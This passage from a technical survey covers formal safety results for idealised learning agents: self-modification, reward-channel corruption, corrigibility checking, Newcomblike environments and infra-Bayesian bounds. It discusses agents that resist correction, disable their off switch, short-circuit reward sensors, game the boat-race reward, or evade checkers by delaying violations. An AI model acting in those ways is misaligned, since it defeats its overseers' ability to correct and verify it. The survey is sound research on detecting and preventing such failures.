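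Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that *some* optimal policy does not modify itself. This is a weak guarantee, because it also holds for the ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues prove that *all* optimal policies of a realistic agent make only harmless changes, which is what a safety proof needs.

Holtman's agent is realistic in this sense, since it rates the future by its present reward function and foresees how a changed successor would act. The theorem still can't replace C1, the reward-preservation constraint, because it assumes that neither the world's responses nor the utility function depends on what the agent has done to itself. The Bribal Cat violates this assumption by rewarding changes the agent makes to itself. The theorem also covers only changes that the agent makes, which excludes the Weasel, and it assumes that the agent knows what each change would do.

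The theorem also does not stop the chess agent from hacking the chess program so that it reports wins. The utility function would stay intact, but its input would no longer show whether the agent had actually won.

Even where it applies, the result has drawbacks as well as benefits. A realistic agent with a badly chosen utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, it will prefer to become an agent that no longer learns. It may also remove its own exploration, because exploring usually lowers expected utility, and then any guarantee that depends on continued exploration no longer holds.

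### An agent that predicts its own actions

Joint AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI, predicts its own actions and treats them as evidence about how the world works.

Weighting hypotheses by how well they predict the agent's own actions, as well as its observations, can mislead the agent. Suppose hypothesis A predicts a robot's light sensor perfectly but gives each of the robot's two possible actions a probability of 1/2. Hypothesis B gives probability 0.9 to each correct sensor reading and 0.9 to each action the robot takes. Every step multiplies A's weight by 0.5 and B's by 0.81, so after ten steps B has gained on A by a factor of about 124, even though B predicts the sensor less accurately.

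In the full model, a third hypothesis that combines A's account of the sensor with B's account of the robot would normally prevent this failure. Wyeth and Hutter therefore prove failure in a more unusual case, the echo world. They adapt an earlier result about a binary sequence in which every second bit copies the bit before it. The universal mixture, a weighted combination of all the hypotheses, never converges on the copying rule. In the echo world, the odd bits are actions and the even bits are percepts. Joint AIXI's model gives the correct echo a probability noticeably below 1 infinitely often, so the probability it assigns to the whole run of echoes shrinks to zero. The probability that ordinary AIXI's model assigns to the run never falls below a fixed positive number, which depends on the model's initial weight for the echo world.

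The proof uses an action sequence that no computer could generate. Wyeth and Hutter consider such sequences because AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, and they know of no useful guarantee about those choices. They treat the actions as if an adversary had picked them, though joint AIXI may never choose actions like these.

Meulemans and colleagues add that joint AIXI is probably not computable even in the weak sense that its hypotheses require, so the record of its interactions with an ordinary world may match none of them. Agents with a reflective oracle avoid this problem. Wyeth and Hutter point out that these agents also have a practical advantage, because a program can approximate them more closely the longer it runs, and no one has shown this for AIXI.

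Part of joint AIXI's trouble comes from hypotheses whose probabilities add up to less than 1. The modified version rescales the mixture's predictions so that they add up to 1, and it does learn environments without randomness. Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to learn random environments as well, but nobody has settled the question.

### Death as missing probability

Universal agents need these incomplete hypotheses because some programs stop producing output, and no general method can identify them in advance. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies:

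$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

Here $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ is the probability of percept $e_t$ after action $a_t$. If no percept arrives, the policy has no new history to act on, so the agent never acts again.

Martin and colleagues prove that a value-maximising agent treats this kind of death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0. Programmers don't have to specify the zero, because futures that don't happen add nothing to the sum the agent maximises.

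In most models of reinforcement learning, subtracting 1 from every reward has no effect on behaviour. Here it can change behaviour, because the value of death stays at zero. Suppose a robot can work safely for 0.7 per step, work dangerously for 0.9 per step with a 10 per cent chance of death at each step, or destroy itself at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are as follows.

| What the robot does | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0, death as missing probability | Rewards from −1 to 0, death as a state whose reward also shifts |
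|---|---|---|---|
| Works safely | 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Works dangerously | 0.43 | −0.05 | −0.57 |
| Destroys itself | 0 | 0 | −1 |

On the first scale, the robot works safely. After the shift, its order of preference is exactly reversed and it destroys itself, because any continued existence has a negative value. In the last column, the designer models death as an explicit state, so its reward shifts with the others and the original order returns.

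The theorems cover the clearest case, in which an agent knows its environment and has an action that leads to certain, immediate death. With non-negative rewards, the agent never takes that action if some other action has a value above zero, and with negative rewards it always takes such an action. Martin and colleagues suggest that the second result might serve as a tripwire, because an agent that wants to die would destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it could improve itself further. They concede that such an agent is itself dangerous. It would also violate the corrigibility requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown.

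An agent that has to learn about its environment can grow confident that it is safe just because it has survived so far. Suppose it starts with equal confidence in two hypotheses, one in which each step kills it with probability 0.1 and an otherwise identical one in which nothing can kill it. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9, so its confidence in that hypothesis falls to 11 per cent after 20 steps and 0.5 per cent after 50. If the dangerous hypothesis is true, the next step still kills the agent with probability 0.1.

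This is sound Bayesian reasoning, but only the agent's own death could support the dangerous hypothesis, and the agent learns nothing from dying. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero on the path it actually takes, even in a risky environment. It may still believe that other actions would kill it. An agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence from experience about whether the jump is deadly, so it goes on believing that it is. The agent becomes less cautious only about risks it takes and survives, which is a problem for any proof that relies on its caution.

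### A corrupted reward signal

An agent with a sound memory and program can still receive false rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In a real case, an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored highly while losing every race.

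They write $\dot R(s)$ for the true reward in state $s$ and $\hat R(s)$ for the observed one. A corruption function $C_s$ connects them:

$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

The agent sees only $\hat R$, but its regret is the *true* reward that it loses compared with a policy that knows the environment. If the environment class $\mathcal M$ contains every reward function and every corruption function, then every policy $\pi$ satisfies

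$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\max_{\pi'}\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi'),$$

where $\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi)$ is the regret of $\pi$ in the worst environment of the class. The best policy can at most halve the regret of the worst one.

The proof pairs each world with another in which every true reward $x$ becomes $1-x$ and the corruption function is changed to keep the observed rewards the same. For example, suppose the robot spends $n$ out of 100 steps in the shower and the rest baking cakes. In one world, each step of baking is worth 1 and each step in the shower is worth 0, and in the other these values are swapped. The robot earns $100-n$ in the first world and $n$ in the second. Since it can't tell them apart, its worst-case regret is at least 50, while the worst policy has a regret of 100. This resembles the lamp robot's choice between two switches, except that the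 lamp robot found out whether the lamp was lit. Here the robot can try everything without making an irreversible mistake and still never learn what its actions were worth.

A positive result therefore needs an assumption about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most $q$ states are corrupt, apart from any that the designers have secured completely, such as those in which the robot is back in the laboratory. Assuming instead that true and observed rewards differ by at most some small amount would exclude the shower and the boat race, where the difference is larger.

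That is still not enough for ordinary Bayesian agents, even in environments that are otherwise easy. An environment is easy here if it is communicating (every state is reachable from every other), the agent can stay in any state, and good states are common, meaning that for any threshold $\delta$, at most a share $\delta$ of the unsecured states has a true reward below $\delta$. With 100 unsecured states, only two of them corrupt, there is an easy class in which the long-run regret per step reaches 0.99. Suppose the agent visits every state and settles on a favourite. In another world with the same readings, the favourite is worth 0.01 and the state with the lowest reading is worth 1. Only those two readings need to be false. For almost all priors, an agent that tries to infer the true reward instead of chasing high readings does no better.

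Randomness helps. A quantilising agent explores all the states, picks one at random from those with a reading of at least $\delta$, and stays there. Let $|\mathcal S|$ be the number of states. At least $(1-\delta)|\mathcal S|$ of them qualify, and at most $q$ of those are corrupt, so the agent's expected true reward per step is at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)|\mathcal S|}\right).$$

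The best choice is $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}$, which limits the long-run regret per step to

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}\right)^2 .$$

With 100 states and two corrupt ones, the bound is 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the Bayesian agents. With one corrupt state in a thousand, it is about 0.06. Random choice helps because corruption tends to occur in the states a maximiser would choose. It would not help if the corrupt states were scattered at random.

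The agent has to randomise over states. An agent that mostly takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one does badly if most actions lead to the shower.

The number $q$ has to count every state the agent could bring about. Suppose the robot can rewire its sensor in any room. Each room then corresponds to two states, one with the sensor intact and one with it rewired, so half of all states are corrupt. The bound rises to 0.91, which is close to no guarantee. The other assumptions are also demanding. Few real tasks let an agent collect reward by staying in one place, and the version of the quantilising agent that drops this assumption has a weaker bound and needs far too much data and computation to run.

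A better remedy, when available, is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. In the usual setting, the robot gets evidence about the shower's reward only while it is in the shower. If a person in the kitchen can also tell the robot what showering is worth, the robot has other evidence to compare with the false reading. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time if the environment is communicating and each state's reward is observable either from a secured state or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, at most $q$ of the observing states can be wrong, so a majority vote gives the true reward. A Bayesian agent that maximises true reward then has zero long-run regret per step.

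This is a much stronger guarantee than the quantilising agent's, and the condition is fairly realistic if people evaluate situations for the robot while it is in the laboratory. But the guarantee covers only false readings that depend on where the agent is. If the person in the kitchen is mistaken about showers, the agent will get the same false reading about them in every room.

### After a successful attack

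All the results so far concern preventing the damage or working around it. Holtman leaves open what happens to a corrigible agent once an attack on its reward function has succeeded. Ideally the agent would degrade gracefully, losing its safety properties gradually instead of all at once. The corrigibility proof does not address whether it would. Because C1 covers every state, one foreseeable attack, however late, removes the guarantee from the first step onwards.

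An agent that foresees its own subversion will prepare for it. Take the car factory after the button press, when an electric car is worth 1 and a petrol car −2. Suppose that an unavoidable fault will strike three steps from now and delete the stop clause from the agent's memory, so that its successor goes back to building ten petrol cars per step. At a discount factor of 0.9, doing nothing is worth

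$$10\,(1+0.9+0.81)-\frac{20\times0.9^3}{1-0.9}=-118.7 .$$

If the agent uses its last sound step to scrap the petrol line, the successor can only build electric cars, and the total is 91.9. The agent therefore scraps the line, which is what the people who control the button would want.

Other preparations are less welcome. If the fault will leave the successor idle, the agent gains by building an automatic electric line that runs without the successor. Adding an off switch to that line would not increase the agent's reward. The same motive leads to both preparations, and whether it serves the people depends on what the fault will do.

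Under Holtman's weaker equivalence, the agent with the combined function $R$ and an agent with only the shutdown function $R_S$ would act alike until step $T$, when the reward function first changes. The factory example shows why this is hard to prove. An agent with only $R_S$ in memory has no stop clause to lose, so the fault doesn't affect it. It leaves the petrol line alone because it expects 100 from electric cars if it does so and 91.9 if it scraps the line. The two agents behave differently even before the fault because they predict different futures.

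A stronger version of C3, the constraint that the world doesn't react to which reward function is in memory, could probably repair the proof. It would require any fault to strike both agents with the same probability and leave both with the same damaged function. An intruder who replaces the whole memory might meet this requirement, but a fault that flips a few bits would leave the two functions different, because $R$ contains passages that $R_S$ lacks. Even if the equivalence were proven, it would end at step $T$, and any assurance after that would have to come from someone who examines the damaged agent.

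### Checking a hacked agent

Nayebi proves by contradiction that no general method of examination exists. Suppose a checker always finished and correctly reported, for any agent and environment, whether the agent had any chance of ever violating corrigibility. For any computer program $P$, we could then build an agent that runs $P$, does nothing else until $P$ finishes, and then disables its off switch. This agent violates corrigibility if and only if $P$ finishes, so the checker could tell for every program whether it ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve.

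Nayebi shows that the argument also applies to more powerful overseers. Checkers that can consult an oracle, such as the transcripts of a debate between AI systems, still fail if the agents they examine can consult the same oracle.

With a finite horizon, however, the checker only has to determine whether the agent violates corrigibility within $H$ steps, so it can run the agent for $H$ steps and look. If chance is involved and each step has finitely many outcomes, it can check every possible sequence of outcomes. Whether $P$ would have finished at step $H+1$ no longer matters, but the guarantee doesn't cover later violations, so a hacked agent that waits until step $H+1$ passes the check.

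Nayebi also claims that the check is *efficient*, because a checker can run a random sample of simulations. This seems too strong, because the property requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero, and sampling cannot confirm that. An agent passes the proposed check if its estimated violation rate is below a quarter, so one that misbehaves in one run out of ten can easily pass. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a violation. Certainty requires checking every possible course of events, and with two outcomes per step over 100 steps there are about $10^{30}$ of them. Sampling still provides a useful statistical guarantee over $H$ steps.

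The undecidability result rules out a method that works for *every* agent, but it's still possible to prove that a particular agent is safe forever. The elimination method in the weasel example does this for any small system with a complete list of states. A checker can also require builders to supply a proof with each agent, and reject every agent that doesn't come with a valid one. Such a checker always finishes and never approves an unsafe agent. It must reject some safe agents, but for a safety check that is better than approving unsafe ones.

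Nayebi mentions restricting agents to a class that can be checked but thinks people are unlikely to accept the restriction. That may be right for general-purpose AI systems, but designers of robot controllers routinely accept it because their synthesis tools produce only controllers that can be checked.

The theorem concerns pairs of agents and environments, so even a simple, checkable agent can be as hard to judge as an arbitrary one if its environment is arbitrary. For instance, the agent might misbehave on a signal that the environment sends only when $P$ finishes. A proof must therefore cover every input the agent could receive, or assume a checkable model of its surroundings. Size can also prevent a check. The halting problem arises only for programs with unlimited memory, and every real computer has finitely many states. But a single kilobyte of memory has about $10^{2466}$ states,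 so a system that is decidable in principle can still be infeasible to check.

If an agent was certified before the attack, a much easier test is to compare its program with a stored copy and shut the agent down if the two differ. Nobody has to work out what the altered program would do. But the test detects only changes to the program, so it misses an intruder who feeds false entries into the agent's memory or reward signal. It can also be defeated by an intruder who can alter the stored copy.

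## Environments that respond to the agent's program

Someone who has a copy of an agent's program can run it to see what the agent is about to do, then arrange the agent's surroundings so that this action is a mistake. A guarantee about the agent's performance can then fail even though its memory, program and reward signal are intact.

### A world built to defeat one policy

The lamp world in which the dud is always the switch that one program would press is a case of this. In the general construction by Lattimore and Hutter, the world contains a copy of the computable policy $\pi$ that it is built to defeat. In each step it feeds the history $h_{<t}$ to the copy, notes the action that comes out, and compares it with the action $a_t$ that the agent really takes:

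$$r_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_t\neq\pi(h_{<t})\\ 0 & \text{if } a_t=\pi(h_{<t}).\end{cases}$$

A computer can run $\pi$ and compare two actions, so this world is computable. An agent that runs $\pi$ earns 0 at every step, while one that always chooses a different action from the copy's earns 1, so their values differ by 1 at every step under any discount schedule.

Suppose $\pi$ starts with "up", repeats an action that earns 1, and switches after an action that earns 0. In its own world it alternates up, down, up, down, and never earns anything. The winning policy plays down, up, down, up, and earns 1 every time. The two sequences differ only by a one-step shift, but $\pi$ cannot switch to the winning one because the copy would change along with it.

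It follows that no computable policy eventually acts as well as possible in every computable environment, a property called strong asymptotic optimality. The average difference is also 1, so a policy that is optimal only on average must be uncomputable too. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) extends the negative result to computable policies that involve chance. An environment can calculate how likely the program is to take each of two actions and reward the less likely one. A program that tosses a fair coin then gets half of the available reward, and no program gets noticeably more.

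This construction does not work against an uncomputable policy, because no program can contain a copy of it. The environment that would make the policy fail is itself uncomputable, so it is not in the class. Being uncomputable does not by itself make a policy strongly optimal, since the earlier argument about long runs of "down" applies to every policy without randomness. Neither argument applies to Inq, the agent that Cohen and colleagues describe, because it is uncomputable and explores at random. Its probability of exploring falls towards zero, but slowly enough that it never stops exploring, as with an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$.

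This does little to help engineers, because every program they can run is computable. The computing power needed to predict a real agent may protect it, since an environment without a shortcut needs about as much as the agent to keep up with it. An attacker who has obtained a neural network's parameters does have that much computing power. Searching for inputs on which the network will err is a limited version of the same construction.

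### Fair and unfair problems

Decision theorists have a related difficulty when they compare rules for making choices, because for any rule one can invent a problem that punishes whoever follows it. In *Fair problem class*, Yudkowsky (2017) proposes setting such problems aside. A problem is fair if the payoff depends only on the agent's choices and policies, not directly on the algorithm that produces them. For example, a problem that pays $10 for option X and nothing for Y is fair, but it would be unfair if it paid the $10 only to agents that chose X because it comes first or last in the alphabet.

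This suggests that a problem is unfair if replacing the agent's program with a different one that would make the same choices in every situation can change the payoff. C3 similarly requires that the world's behavior not depend on which reward function is in the agent's memory.

Newcomb's problem passes the test. The agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque one, and it can take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory judges an act by its effects, so it recommends taking both boxes, since the choice can no longer affect what is in them. Its followers leave with $1,000 if the predictor is reliable. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats the decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and selects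 the output that would have the best results. The predictor's forecast also depends on that output, so the theory recommends taking only the opaque box, and its followers leave with $1,000,000. Any other program that takes only the opaque box gets the same amount, however it reaches that choice.

Suppose an examiner reads the agent's program and pays $1,000,000 unless the program implements functional decision theory. The agent's choice doesn't affect the payment. The problem is unfair because the examiner would pay if someone replaced the program with a table listing the same choices.

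The case for excluding such problems is that they don't measure the quality of a decision theory. The punished agent had no better choice, and an equivalent problem exists that punishes each of its rivals instead. According to the forum post *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, the paper on functional decision theory notes that no algorithm can do well on all decision problems. Comparing decision theories therefore requires some restriction on the problems used, and this one at least leaves only problems in which different choices could have earned more.

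One objection is that the line between fair and unfair problems is drawn to suit a favoured theory. A defender of causal decision theory could draw it more tightly and say that payoffs may depend on what an agent does but not on forecasts of what it will do. Newcomb's problem would then be unfair, and functional decision theory would lose its best example. Each side can therefore win on the problems it calls fair. The substitution test has the advantage of not naming any theory, but its supporters still have to explain why payoffs may depend on forecasts and not on programs. The usual answer is that people respond to forecasts of each other's behaviour. But people also respond to the kind of program they are dealing with, for instance when a regulator bans a type of system regardless of how it behaves. Similarly, one commenter on the forum post says that demands too specific for any general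 algorithm to always meet seem fair, because people encounter such demands in real life, for example from toddlers.

The problem in that post's title is harder to classify. An agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has less computing power than the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor, so it knows what is in the opaque box before it chooses, and taking both boxes seems to earn an extra $1,000. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can work out that an agent of this type will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. A simpler program that takes one box without checking gets $1 million. The predictor's only task is to forecast the choice, but it has to judge by the type of program, so it might treat two programs differently even if they would make the same choice.

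There is also a dispute about how well functional decision theory is defined. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate probabilities supposing that a function returns something other than its actual output.

Fairness does not exclude the world built to defeat $\pi$. Once built, that world is a fixed rule from histories and actions to rewards, so any program that acts like $\pi$ does equally badly in it, whatever its code. A safety theorem that covers all fair computable environments therefore still covers, for every computable agent, one in which that agent earns nothing. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, use worlds that simulate the agent instead of excluding them. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well on average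 across many such worlds, and propose its average score as a measure of that ability.

### What a reward learner settles on

The agents in Newcomb's problem know the rules, but a learning agent has to discover from its rewards what each action is worth, and this goes wrong when the rewards depend on its policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study a model in which the rewards and the next state can depend on both the action the agent takes and the probabilities with which it chooses.

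The motivating example is a self-driving car that can drive carefully or aggressively. If it picks a style at random each day and other drivers don't know which, careful driving will probably look better, because the harm it prevents outweighs the lost time. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they are careful, drivers cut them off and deny them right of way. Journeys take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Testing the car among drivers who don't know its policy would therefore not show how well the policy works once they do.

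In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability $p$ that the agent takes only the opaque box. It puts 10 in that box with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it empty. The other box holds 5.

| Probability $p$ of taking one box | Expected reward for one box | Expected reward for both | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
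| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In general, taking one box earns $10p$, taking both earns $5+10p$, and the policy earns $5+5p$ on average. The best policy always takes one box and earns 10. But a learner that estimates the value of each action finds that taking both earns 5 more at every value of $p$, so it shifts towards taking both. As it does so, its average reward falls to 5.

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this for learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. If such a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the policy it converges to is *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes has the highest expected reward given that the agent follows that policy. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in the table. But if the predictor forecasts each actual choice perfectly and the agent can't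 randomise unpredictably, taking one box earns 10 and taking both earns 5, so an ordinary learner learns to take one.

The loss can be much larger than half. In another example from the same paper, action 1 always earns 1 more than action 2, but both rewards are reduced by $100(p-\tfrac12)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of action 1. The best policy has $p=0.505$ and earns about 0.5. The only ratifiable policy always chooses action 1 and earns −24.

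An environment can have more than one ratifiable policy. Suppose two copies of a program each choose $a$ or $b$, and each copy gets 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing $a$, always choosing $b$, and choosing $a$ with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, though the last earns only 2/3 on average. The theorem does not determine which of these a learner will reach.

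Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities and survives if Death goes to the other one. Death knows the agent's policy and goes where it expects the agent to be. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner can't do this, because it almost always picks its current favourite and picks the alternative only with a small probability $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ it survives less than one time in ten. Each failure lowers its estimate for the favourite until the other city becomes the favourite, and this cycle repeats forever. Learners that vary their probabilities more smoothly can choose evenly, but Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem where these learners don't settle either, because each round of learning near the only ratifiable policy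 tends to push them away from it.

Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to depend only partly on the agent's policy. Some learners do well even in extreme cases, such as rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy. But a proof that a learner converges to the best policy in ordinary environments does not apply to environments that depend on the policy.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

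An agent surrounded by predictors and copies of itself can hardly have the true environment among its hypotheses. One alternative is to assume nothing about the environment and guarantee only that the agent does about as well as the best strategy on a fixed list. Kosoy and Pathak report in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) that this usually takes an infeasible amount of data in reinforcement learning.

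Infra-Bayesianism, the theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel behind the worst-case agent of Aryal and colleagues, keeps the list of hypotheses but allows each one to be incomplete. A hypothesis $h$ assigns to each action $x$ a *set* $h(x)$ of probability distributions over outcomes. In every round the environment may use any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent values an action by the worst distribution allowed and looks for the action with the best worst case:

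$$v_h(x)=\min_{P\in h(x)}\mathbb{E}_P[r],\qquad V_h=\max_x v_h(x).$$

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects fairly well, but not the behaviour of people, who may also treat the robot differently because of what it did earlier. The robot can use exact probabilities for the objects and sets of probabilities for the people.

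Aryal and colleagues tested the idea with two slot-machine arms, which pay 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In a safe world, neither arm can produce a loss. In a risky world, each pull of the better-paying arm also has a chance of losing 1,000, which their results imply is 1 per cent. If the agent knows which arm is which, the expected rewards per pull are as follows.

| | Safe world | Risky world | Worst case |
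|---|---|---|---|
| High-paying arm | 0.7 | −9.3 | −9.3 |
| Low-paying arm | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A Bayesian agent that assigns probability $\alpha$ to the risky world values the high-paying arm at $0.7-10\alpha$, so it pulls that arm if $\alpha$ is below 4 per cent. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probabilities to the two worlds and pulls the low-paying arm, which guarantees an expected 0.3 per pull.

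In the experiment, the agents also had to learn which arm was which. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that had assumed only 1 per cent were had a median regret of about 610. The infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, the same as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, a Bayesian agent with the correct prior had a median regret of 0.4. The infra-Bayesian agent's was 39.6, because it gave up 0.4 on nearly every pull to avoid a danger present in only 1 per cent of worlds.

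### Keeping to a plan

Judging by the worst case creates a problem when new information arrives. Suppose a robot will see either a red or a green light. After red, it earns 1 whatever it does. After green, it can take a guaranteed 0.4 or make a bet that pays 1 in world A and 0 in world B. Green has probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B.

| Plan for a green light | Value in A | Value in B | Worst case |
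|---|---|---|---|
| Take 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Bet | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Before seeing the light, the robot should plan to bet. But if it sees green and then considers only what can still happen, it abandons that plan, because the bet's worst case is 0 and the certain payment is 0.4.

Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by recording what the robot would have earned after red. Each world becomes a formula $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[f]+b$, where $f$ is the reward still to come, $\lambda$ is the probability of what the robot saw, and $b$ is the value of the branch that didn't happen. After green, A becomes $0.9\,\mathbb{E}[f]+0.1$ and B becomes $0.1\,\mathbb{E}[f]+0.9$. The worst cases are again 0.46 and 0.9, so the robot bets as planned. If the agent has only one probability distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

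Choosing the action with the best worst case does not by itself solve Newcomb's problem. If the agent only knows that the opaque box may be full or empty, then under Bell and colleagues' payoffs the worst case is 0 for taking only that box and 5 for taking both, so it takes both. Aryal and colleagues avoid this by letting the set of possibilities depend on the policy. With 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the other, their agent takes only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55 per cent, and this is the best policy. But they gave the agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to consider, and any agent that compares whole policies would have done the same.

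### How much is lost while learning

If the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, it has to learn, and a theorem can bound what this costs. The usual measure is regret against the best policy for the actual environment. In infra-Bayesian theorems it is regret against the value that the true hypothesis $h^*$ guarantees:

$$R_T=T\,V_{h^*}-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right].$$

Zero infra-Bayesian regret is a much easier standard to meet than matching an informed agent. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the agent knows only that arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, that arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities may change at every step. It always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per step. If the probabilities stay at 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, the agent averages 0.3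 less per step than an informed agent, indefinitely, but its infra-Bayesian regret is zero.

In the world built to defeat $\pi$, the hypothesis that any action can yield any reward from 0 to 1 is true, but it guarantees only 0, so an agent that never receives any reward has no regret. The theorem still holds when the environment simulates the agent, but here it guarantees no reward above 0. A more specific hypothesis gives a higher guarantee if it is true. Appel and Kosoy note that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that a learner with low regret on all of them does about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. If "arm 1 always yields at least 0.6" is one of the learner's hypotheses and is true, the learner's average reward has to approach at least 0.6.

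*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proved the first of the recent bounds, which applies to hypotheses that are linear constraints on the probabilities of outcomes. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the geometry of the constraints. $Z$ is the dimension of the hypothesis space and $W$ is the number of constraints.

| Result | Setting | Regret grows as | Computing time |
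|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, 2024 | Linear constraints | $Z^2\sqrt{WT}$ | No guarantee |
| Appel and Kosoy, 2025 | Linear constraints | $Z\sqrt{WT}$ | No guarantee |
| Appel and Kosoy, 2025 | $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions | $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ | Not efficient |
| Kosoy and Pathak, 2026 | Linear constraints, with actions and outcomes in balls | $\sqrt{T}$ | Polynomial |

With regret of order $\sqrt T$, the average shortfall per round shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. The best earlier bound for episodes grew as $T^{2/3}$. Kosoy and Pathak show that no learner can improve on $\sqrt T$ in their setting, apart from logarithmic factors.

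Their learner maintains a guess about which average outcomes each action can have, and plays the action with the best worst case under that guess. If the outcomes it observes don't fit, it enlarges the guess. Each enlargement is substantial, so there are only about $\log T$ of them. The learner may never discover everything that the true hypothesis allows, but it misses only behaviour that the environment never shows. Their first version played each action for a fixed number of rounds and had regret of order $T^{2/3}$. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model to which they had given their notes, improved this to $\sqrt T$ by having the learner abandon an action as soon as the evidence against the guess is strong enough.

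The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes lie in a simplex instead of a ball. This seriously limits the efficient case, because a simplex is the natural shape when each outcome is one of finitely many possibilities. The problem remains hard even if the agent knows the true hypothesis, because finding the action with the best worst case is already hard. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding that action is easy but learning is still hard. If there are only a few actions, however, an older algorithm for adversarial environments efficiently achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$.

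All of these bounds also assume that the agent can try again. Every action remains available in every round, and each episode starts from the same state, so a bad choice does harm in at most one round or episode.

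## Mistakes that cannot be undone in an unknown world

Suppose an agent must make a single, irreversible choice between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. It has the same structure as the lamp robot's choice between two switches, and it shows why nobody can guarantee a learning agent a high reward without further assumptions.

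As with the switches, an agent that doesn't randomise can't guarantee any reward. Choosing by a fair coin guarantees an expected reward of 1/2 per step, which is the best possible. With ten actions, only one of which leads to Heaven, the best guarantee falls to 1/10. These figures are averages over the agent's random choice, and in any single run the agent gets either the full reward or none.

Often the agent also has a familiar option. Suppose this option gives a reward of 0.6 per step, while an untried action leads to either Heaven or Hell. Never trying the action gives a regret of 0.4 per step if it leads to Heaven, and trying it gives a regret of 0.6 per step if it leads to Hell. The lowest regret the agent can guarantee without randomising is therefore 0.4 per step. If it tries the action with probability $p$, its expected regret per step is $0.4(1-p)$ in the first case and $0.6p$ in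 the second. Both equal 0.24 at $p=0.4$. But an agent that takes this gamble guarantees an expected reward of only 0.36 per step, compared with 0.6 if it keeps to the familiar option. A designer who wants low regret and one who wants a high minimum reward would therefore build different agents. For either agent, worst-case regret grows in proportion to time, so the average per step does not shrink the longer the agent runs.

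### Assumptions that remove the problem

According to Plaut and colleagues, researchers usually get around the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every error, that it has prior knowledge of the dangers, or that it can get outside help.

| Group | Assumption | Effect on Heaven or Hell |
|---|---|---|
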